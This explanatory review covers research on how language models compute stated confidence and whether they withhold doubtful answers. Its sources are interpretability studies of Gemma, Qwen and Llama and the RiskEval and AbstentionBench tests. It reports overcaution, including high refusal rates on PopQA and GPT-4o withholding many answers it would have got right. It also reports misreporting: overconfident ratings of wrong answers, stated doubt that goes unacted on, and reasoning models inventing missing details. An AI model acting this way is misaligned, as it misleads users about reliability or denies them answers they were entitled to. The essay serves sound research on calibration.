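For each token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list in turn before the model picks the next token. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers. The list of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property of the text often corresponds to a direction in that space.

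A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, which researchers fit to predict something such as whether an answer is right. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the output changes. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, to test how much of the first run's behaviour they reproduce. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so a causal claim requires an intervention such as steering or patching.

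### An assessment stored right after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, and it got 77.4% right. In a second run, they showed it each question with its own answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct, in ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

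The prompt contains the question, the answer, a line break, the instructions for the rating, and a final colon, in that order. The model writes the category after the colon. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the line break depend on the question and the answer but not on the instructions. Any confidence found in those activations therefore cannot be a response to the request for a rating.

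To find a direction for confidence, the researchers took the average activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". They used only right answers for this, so the direction does more than separate right from wrong. They then added it to the activations at one position and one layer:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the original list of activations, $\mathbf{v}$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. At the line break, adding the direction raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon the same thing happened later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, steering did nothing.

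Steering and patching the activations at the last token before the answer also did not change the confidence rating. Those activations directly produce the first word of the answer, so changing them should have moved the rating if stated confidence were a report of how strongly the model favoured that word. A probe could partly predict the later rating from this position, but much less well than from the line break.

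For the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer with an uninformative average, which brought confident ratings down to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at a single position and measured how much of the loss came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. A 24.3% recovery would bring a rating that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 back to about 0.24.

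A swap experiment suggests that the line break holds the model's confidence in its answer, rather than just the answer's content for the model to judge later. When activations from a low-confidence question replaced those at the line break of a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Activations from another high-confidence question had much less effect, although their content was just as unrelated to the answer being rated.

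A last experiment traced how information about confidence reaches the rating. Each token's computation draws on earlier tokens, and researchers can cut individual connections between them. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the final colon's connections to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control cut did. Cutting the colon's connection to the line break in layers 30 to 36 changed about 21%, and cutting the line break's connection to the answer in layers 22 to 28 changed about 20%. So the model gathers information about confidence from the answer, stores it at the line break, and retrieves it from there when it writes the rating.

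The share of stated confidence that takes this route is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant pathway but not the only one. The 24.3% recovery is stronger evidence that the pathway exists than that it dominates, although restoring one position in one layer, with everything else still corrupted, would understate its share. Results from the longer prompt give some further support for dominance. Blocking all later tokens from drawing on the last token of the answer changed 50% of the ratings, but only 20% changed when the line break could still draw on that token.

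The main results also held for school-subject and mathematics questions, for numerical ratings, and for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break still worked. Erasing the information there made no difference, because the written reasoning, especially its end, held enough of the same information to replace it.

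### What this means for an answer already written

When a model states its confidence after an answer, it is largely assessing words it has already written. In the Eiffel Tower reply, "Empire State Building" would already be part of the text the model uses to produce a rating. A model can also write a name without any sign of hesitation and then rate it at 60%, since the rating comes from a partly separate computation.

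The rating run showed no effect before the answer. Because the answer was already part of the prompt, the experiment could test only whether the rating would change, not whether more doubt at that point would have led to a different answer. The missing effect also doesn't mean that confidence is absent before an answer. In the multiple-choice experiments of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The model had already seen the options by then, so it had something to assess. Before the options appeared, the figure was close to zero.

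A stored assessment can also affect what the model writes next. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers, asked whether each was correct, and then had it answer again. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

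The activations at the line break predicted which wrong answers the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and other visible measures. They predicted much less well which changes to a wrong answer would succeed (0.614), but the visible measures did no better than chance on that task. The stated confidence therefore conveys only part of the model's assessment. Even with the full assessment, the model accepted most wrong answers.

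Reasoning models have more opportunity to act on doubt because they can revise an answer they propose partway through their reasoning. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers added a confidence direction to the model's activations at the last token of the sentence proposing an answer. This changed whether the model backtracked from the proposed answer, and it worked more reliably than rewriting the reasoning to sound more or less confident. Confidence formed after a draft answer can therefore influence the final one, and this influence seems to depend more on the activations than on the words.

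### An accuracy signal in a different direction

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that a model's stated confidence does not follow its accuracy closely, even though its activations contain good information about accuracy. One would expect a closer match if the model assessed its answers automatically. Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt. One asked only for a solution to a problem, one asked only for the model's confidence that it could solve the problem, and one asked for its confidence followed by a solution. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

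To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model attempt each question 50 times and took the share of right answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, a probe on the activations from the first prompt predicted this share with a correlation of 0.80. The pattern the probe detects is called an internal accuracy signal because researchers can use it to predict how likely the model is to be right, whether or not the model says so. A second probe, on activations from the confidence prompt, predicted the number that the model would state.

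Each probe has a direction, given by its weights, and the cosine of the angle between them shows how far the two agree:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{w}_c}{\|\mathbf{w}_a\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_c\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_a$ holds the weights for accuracy and $\mathbf{w}_c$ holds the weights for stated confidence. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were nearly orthogonal.

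A single pair of directions could miss a connection between confidence and accuracy, so Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions for each. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 for random sets. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its explanatory power. However, the accuracy directions accounted for only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy, so this check covers less of the accuracy signal than the correlation of 0.80 might suggest.

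Orthogonal directions can still give related readings. The axes of an ordinary graph are at right angles, yet if all the points lie along a diagonal, one coordinate predicts the other perfectly. For activations with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the two readings have covariance

$$\text{Cov}(\mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{h},\ \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\, \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_c$$

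where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations. This can be well above zero even when $\mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{w}_c = 0$. The best-matched combinations from the two sets did in fact correlate, at up to 0.40 in one layer. The geometry suggests that the model's stated confidence does not come from the direction that best predicts accuracy. It leaves room for a moderate relationship between the two.

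Steering gives more direct evidence that a model's stated confidence can change without a change in its ability. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B stated an average confidence of 64.7% without steering. The strongest steering settings lowered this to 23.1% or raised it to 99.0%. The model rated the problems without solving them, so its ability to solve them was the same throughout. A steering direction derived from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence ranged from 6.0% to 76.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B's ranged only from 52.7% to 64.3%.

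### Rating and solving in one reply

The relationship between confidence and accuracy changed with the task. Miao and Ungar computed a direction for each as a difference between averages, for example between questions that received high and low confidence. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were somewhat aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26 (at layer 21). When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63 (at layer 15). Because these values come from different layers, their difference does not give the change at any one layer, but with the joint prompt the cosine was negative at every layer.

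Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that signs of effort on a hard problem raise the stated confidence. That explanation is doubtful because the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem, rather than the work of solving it, may reverse the relationship.

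Researchers steered a model's stated confidence by altering its activations as it rated its confidence and then solved the problem in the same response. The further they moved the rating, the more accuracy fell. Because the rating came before the answer, the change in confidence could have caused the drop, but so could the disturbance to the activations.

All of these models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the detailed geometric results come from Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar leave open whether larger models, which have more dimensions, show the same separation.

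### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce high confidence in a wrong answer. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then gave a confidence score from 0 to 99 for each answer. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation, changing only the wrong answer to the correct one.

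As a measure of confidence they took the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, just before it writes the rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the raw score from which the model computes the probability of the first token of the number $c$. The high set $\mathcal{H}$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and the low set $\mathcal{L}$ contains six from 0 to 30. The researchers kept the cases where the true answer lowered $L$ sharply, which means that the model had been more likely to give its own error a high rating than a low one.

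They then traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, 3,000 of 527,743 possible connections were enough to reproduce most of it. On two sets of questions, removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers in both models. The components that mattered were mainly in the middle and late layers. Of the ten most important components for Qwen2.5-3B on one set of questions, eight were also in the top ten on both other sets.

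A control experiment indicates that these components raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, presumably including right answers. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with other phrases. For example, the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", and they replaced this with the true answer "politician", the synonym "political leader", the plausible but wrong "priest" and the unrelated "board game". Over the whole sample, the true answer lowered the confidence measure by 8.50 on average, a synonym by 8.24, a plausible wrong answer by 7.71 and an unrelated phrase by 8.68, so any replacement had about the same effect. This fits the earlier finding that models state higher confidence in an answer presented as their own.

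This result is limited because Zhao and colleagues searched only among errors where the true answer lowered confidence. When they repeated the search on errors where the true answer raised it, none of the top ten components matched those from the first search. The model therefore contains parts that favour the truth on some questions. The 74% to 79% figures apply to one kind of overconfident error and do not measure how common it is.

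Zhao and colleagues also compared the components behind high confidence with those that Qwen2.5-3B uses to retrieve the facts for an answer. Only about three of the top ten were the same. One would expect more overlap if confidence directly reflected how well the model had retrieved the facts. The pattern of middle and late layers recurred in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but the study did not test a model of the size that most people use.

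### Doubt expressed in words

A model may produce a requested confidence number differently from a hedge in an ordinary sentence. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines the wording of replies. They define a reply's expressed uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing it, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more uncertainty than "Bournemouth". They had another language model score the replies.

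Researchers took the questions whose answers expressed the most and the least doubt, and subtracted the average activations for the low-doubt group from those for the high-doubt group. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made their replies express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction derived from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

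The activations came from the last token of the question, so they contain some information about how doubtful the reply will sound before the reply begins. The confidence ratings in Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, depended on the finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues also checked that the answers in their experiment contained no hedges, so the stored confidence did not come from cautious wording. Neither study compares the two directions, and a hedge and a percentage from the same model may well have different sources.

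To see whether the wording matched the model's actual uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

measures how much the answers disagree. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and an even split between two meanings gives about 0.69. The table shows how this measure correlated with expressed uncertainty on three sets of questions, before any steering.

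| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Refusals on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 14.0% |

Expressed doubt only partly matches entropy, and the match is closer in the one large model. Some of the very low correlations are probably due to the measure. A model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt, but its replies all mean the same thing, so their entropy is 0, which counts as certainty. The two lowest correlations, 0.05 and 0.08, came from the two models that refused most often on PopQA. Answers that expressed doubt without refusing were also rare in the original output, so these models mostly either answered without expressing doubt or declined to answer.

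The direction controls how certain an answer sounds and whether the model declines to answer, not the facts in the answer. When Ji and colleagues used it to make Llama 3.1 8B's doubtful answers sound less certain, the share of correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4% because the model declined to answer some questions it would have got right.

### Whether confidence can be both rich and inaccurate

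Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a rich evaluation of the answer. Miao and Ungar describe it as largely detached from accuracy. The two claims rest on different experiments:

| | Models | What receives a rating | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B and two others | A given answer | How interventions change the rating |
| Miao and Ungar | Three models, 7–8B | The chance of solving a question, before any answer | The angle between confidence and accuracy |
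| Zhao and colleagues | Two models, 3B, with a check at 7B | The model's own answer | Components behind high ratings of errors |
| Ji and colleagues | Three models, 7–8B, and one of 70B | Nothing; a judge scores the wording | Agreement with consistency across answers |

Miao and Ungar measured the angle for ratings given before any answer, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the idea that a model stores an assessment after the answer.

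In Gemma 3 27B, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects a good deal of information beyond token probability, but that information need not be about whether the answer is correct. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

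*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested the part of stated confidence that token probability could not predict. In four models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, this part separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49), though it helped predict whether the model would later keep its answer. So stated confidence can reflect an elaborate assessment, but what that assessment adds to token probability has little to do with accuracy. The result is less clear for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted accuracy better than token probability in four of seven comparisons, probably because the probability of one final token is a poor summary of a long chain of reasoning.

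"Detached" is too strong, because an AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance, which orthogonal directions do not rule out. Miao and Ungar also conclude that the model is poorly calibrated because it fails to read out what it already encodes, not because it lacks knowledge. Their correlation of 0.80 supports this for the questions they used, but they trained the probe on thousands of activations paired with known results, which the model does not have when it states a number. The probe may also have picked up features such as a problem's topic or type, which predict difficulty but are not the model's own assessment. Kumaran and colleagues could decode correctness even at positions where steering had no effect on the rating, so information in the activations is not necessarily available when the model states its confidence.

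The accuracy signal is also weaker for a single answer than for the average of 50 attempts. In the multiple-choice experiments of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran obtained 0.66 just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, about the same as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined. A linear probe did not find much unused information about accuracy at that point, and even if the model had reported the signal faithfully, it would still have given many wrong answers high confidence.

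## Whether a model that doubts its answer withholds it

Even an imperfect confidence signal could prevent errors if the model declined to answer whenever its confidence was low. The right threshold for declining depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance that the answer is right is $c$, the expected score from answering is

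$$c \cdot 1 + (1-c)(-\lambda) = c(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is 0 or more, which means

$$c \ge \tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 10$, the threshold $\tau$ is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model with a confidence of 0.85 should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

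The same rule gives a score for a whole set of questions. Let $s$ be the share of questions that the model answers and $a$ its accuracy on them. Dividing the average score by $1+\lambda$ makes different penalties comparable:

$$\frac{s\,[a-(1-a)\lambda]}{1+\lambda} = s\,(a-\tau)$$

A model that always abstains scores 0, so answering beats abstaining only if accuracy on the answered questions is above the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model hedged 40, of which 40% were right, and stated 60 plainly, of which 90% were right. With a penalty of 4, giving all 100 answers scores 70 − 30 × 4 = −50, while giving only the 60 plain ones scores 54 − 6 × 4 = 30. With a penalty of 10, even the plain answers score −6 in total, so the model should withhold everything.

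*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, where a right answer adds $1-\tau$ to the score and a wrong one subtracts $\tau$. The paper also states that the rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure the model knows its true chance of success.

### Penalties that hardly change behaviour

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced RiskEval, a test that includes the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and varies it from 0.1 to 100. They ran it on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two models that reason at length before answering. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains very hard expert questions, GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K, which contains school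 mathematics problems. The prompt included the scoring rule, the option to reply "ABSTAIN" for a score of 0, and a request for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence.

As the penalty rose, the models abstained on an almost constant share of questions. Their stated confidence also stayed constant, as it should, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But a model that applied the rule would have withheld many more answers at a penalty of 100 than at a penalty of 1.

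Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to abstain if the stated confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference. They infer that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which simple prompting can't override. However, both prompts also included a request for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. The models also had to work out the threshold themselves, because the prompt gave only the penalty.

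Finally, the researchers applied the rule outside the model. They compared each stated confidence with $\tau$ and counted the answer only if the confidence was high enough. The table gives average scores for penalties of 10 or more, on the scale where always abstaining scores 0.

| | Questions | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
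| GPT-5-mini | HLE | 67.0% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| | GPQA | 85.9% | 0.089 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | HLE | 50.6% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| | GPQA | 67.5% | 0.089 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HLE | 88.8% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| | GPQA | 94.5% | 0.066 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HLE | 84.7% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| | GPQA | 96.5% | 0.159 | −0.149 | −0.058 |

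The outside rule raised every model's score on both sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models "know" they might be wrong but lack the agency or strategy to act on it.

### How much the models "know"

The paper's results support only part of that conclusion. On HLE, the expected calibration error of the ten models ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next stated an average confidence of 93.5%, but its calibration error was 0.82, so its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. It stated little doubt that it could act on, and an outside rule based on its stated confidence still accepted many wrong answers.

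The improvement from the outside rule is also weaker evidence than it looks. When accuracy is far below the threshold, answers lose points on average, so any method of withholding more of them raises the score. Withholding half at random would halve the loss. On HLE, the outside rule scored below 0 for all ten models, so withholding every answer would have been better than relying on the stated confidence. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, probably because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers.

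On HLE, stated confidence was of some use for ranking answers, at least for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash. Its score implies that it got at most about 47% of its answers right. If one drops its answers in order, starting with the least confident, the accuracy of the remaining answers averages 53% over all possible cutoffs. That is still far below the 91% that a penalty of 10 requires.

GPT-5-mini's results on GPQA show the gap between words and decisions more clearly, because its stated confidence there was fairly well calibrated. It stated 86% confidence on average, below the lowest threshold in this group of penalties, but answered anyway. Only 16% of its decisions agreed with the rule applied to its own stated confidence. It lost 0.188 points per question on the normalised scale as a result, and could have avoided most of that loss by always abstaining.

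So the models did not act on the numbers they stated, whether or not those numbers were accurate. On GPQA, several models had useful doubts that they didn't act on. On HLE, the larger problem was that the models expressed too little doubt.

### Why a stated threshold may have no effect

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for a model to follow the rule: abstention must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. He tested each separately on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the threshold, so the models did not have to derive it from a penalty.

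The wording of the offer to abstain strongly affected how often the models abstained. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of factual questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of their chance of being right.

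Moon then tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own confidence. He showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer. These small models could not apply the rule even with both numbers in the prompt. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

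More capable models do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that always abstains. A high rate of abstention can therefore come from the format of the request, and only a test that varies the threshold can show whether the model is responding to the risk.

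Larger models seem to have trouble combining the steps. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. Under the same scoring, they refused 93% to 99% of the time when the task was a blind choice among four boxes, with no question to answer. The models could therefore weigh a gamble, but they mostly failed to do so while solving a problem.

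Wu and colleagues tried two ways to help models decide whether to submit an answer. The first used one prompt that instructed the model to answer, estimate its confidence and then calculate whether to submit the answer, all within one reply. The second used three separate calls to the model, passing each result to the next call. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, the six models averaged −3.47 points per question when the prompt only stated the scoring rule, −3.43 with the steps in one reply, and −1.31 with separate calls. GPT-4o improved from −3.21 to −0.05.

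These scores are not divided by $1+\lambda$, and even the best is slightly worse than the score for refusing every question. With small penalties, where a guess is worthwhile, separate calls lowered the scores a little. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The comparison is still useful because it changes the procedure while keeping the models and questions the same, and because writing a confidence estimate before the decision was not enough to improve that decision.

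### Confidence inside the model does affect abstention

The tests so far measure whether abstention responds to a penalty or a threshold. Even when it doesn't, it can still depend on the model's confidence in each answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in March 2026, examined whether it does, using 1,000 four-option factual questions.

When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining. They told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o then answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%.

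The model's confidence in the first round, which the researchers derived from token probabilities, predicted when it would abstain in the second. A 10-percentage-point rise in confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

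Withholding answers helped users less than the strength of this relationship suggests. For every 1,000 questions, errors fell from 363 to 134, but right answers also fell, from 637 to 300. About 60% of the withheld answers would probably have been right, compared with 69% of those the model gave. Under the scoring rule above, GPT-4o's choices scored better than both answering everything and withholding everything only for penalties between about 1.5 and 2.2. The model withheld answers it was less sure of, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for its choices to score best outside that range.

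To test whether confidence affects the decision to abstain, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence while it decided. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

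The researchers found the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstention option with questions on which the two were close. A weakness of this design is that the direction may carry some of the model's tendency to choose the abstention option, as well as its confidence in the answer.

Abstention also depended heavily on the model and the wording. The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, while the other four models abstained on 27% to 82%. When the prompt gave an explicit threshold and told the model to rate its confidence silently first, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it already had an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on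 fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases and use the one that produced the most abstention.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

In experiments from June 2026, Kumaran separated a model's answer from its decision to give that answer. The model first answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated its confidence. Kumaran did not mention the option to abstain until after both steps. The model then received its own answer, along with any written reasoning, and chose either to show the answer to a fictitious user or to reply "I don't know". Kumaran tested eight models, four of which reasoned before answering.

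On every set of questions, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points for the models that answered directly and from 5 to 26 points for the reasoning models. Models therefore withhold some of their errors when given a separate opportunity to do so, but even the model with the largest difference would still show the user many wrong answers.

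Kumaran then compared how well stated confidence predicted two outcomes, whether the model would abstain and whether its answer was right:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Stated confidence was a better guide to whether the model would abstain than to whether its answer was true. The difference averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For token probability, the difference was close to 0.

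Part of this gap could arise automatically. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, even if they tracked the truth poorly. But in the models that answered directly, part of the stated confidence could not be predicted from token probability. That part did not help to identify right answers, yet it still predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64. A rating that was only a noisy estimate of accuracy would not contain a part that predicted abstention but not correctness.

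The activations of Gemma 4 31B show the same pattern. Just after the model answered, and before any prompt mentioned abstention, a probe of these activations reached an AUROC of 0.94 in predicting whether the model would later withhold its answer, compared with 0.66 in predicting whether the answer was correct. The activations fell into two clearly separate groups. The smaller group made up 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

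Kumaran also steered this model along a direction derived from stated confidence, after removing what it shared with token probability. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. The direction came from activations recorded before abstaining was an option, so this experiment avoids the weakness of the earlier steering experiment. The two experiments are good evidence that confidence inside the model influences whether it withholds an answer. They also explain why withholding prevents fewer errors than one might hope, since a model can be ready to commit to a wrong answer.

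### One pass and two steps

The experiments ask for the decision at different points and give the model different things to work with:

| | What the model has when it decides | What the prompt supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The question, and any reasoning so far | A penalty | Abstention hardly changes with the penalty |
| Wu and colleagues, separate calls | Its finished answer and stated confidence | A penalty | Better scores when the penalty is high |
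| *Causal Evidence* | The question and the answer options | An option to abstain, or a threshold | Less confident answers are more likely to disappear |
| Kumaran | Its finished answer, and any reasoning | A choice between the answer and "I don't know" | More abstention after wrong answers |

The results seem to conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Wang and colleagues changed the penalty and looked for a change in behaviour, while Kumaran kept the request the same and compared one answer with another. A model could produce both results by always withholding the fifth of its answers it was least confident in. Its abstention rate in RiskEval would not change with the penalty, and its confidence would predict which answers it withheld.

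Timing may be another part of the explanation. A model that replies directly must start answering or abstaining before it has a finished answer to assess. In a two-step design, the prompt already contains the finished answer, so the model can use the assessment that forms just after an answer to decide whether to withhold it. Multiple-choice questions that show the options fall in between, because the model can compare them before it picks one.

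But timing can't be the whole explanation. GPQA questions also come with options, and several of the models in RiskEval wrote out their reasoning first, so they had material to assess before committing, yet they still answered too often. Wu and colleagues' single-reply prompt also put the confidence estimate before the decision, with little benefit. Their separate calls changed more than the order, since the last call contained only a confidence figure and a payoff to calculate. This fits their finding that models handle a gamble well when they don't have to solve a problem at the same time.

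A developer should not rely on a single prompt to make a model withhold doubtful answers. A second call, or ordinary code that compares the model's confidence with a threshold, is more likely to change the outcome, but either is limited by how accurate that confidence is. Moon found that the threshold check worked well at 0.5 when he had adjusted the confidence on the same questions. When he adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the check did worse at 0.75 than giving the model the option to reply "I abstain".

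### Questions that have no definite answer

In all these tests, every question had an answer, and abstaining was right only if the model was unlikely to find it. Users also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight.

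AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, some rest on a false premise, and others concern events after the model's training or matters that nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on these questions. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to its performance.

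Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, relative to comparable models without it. The two models often invented the missing information and gave a definite final answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models fail to abstain on unsolvable problems, even though they internally distinguish them from solvable ones.

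AbstentionBench defines abstention more broadly than the other studies and counts replies that express uncertainty or caveats. Some of its successes are therefore hedged answers, so the rate at which models withheld an answer must be lower than the reported abstention rate. A small language model graded the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A system prompt that encouraged abstention raised the rates, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

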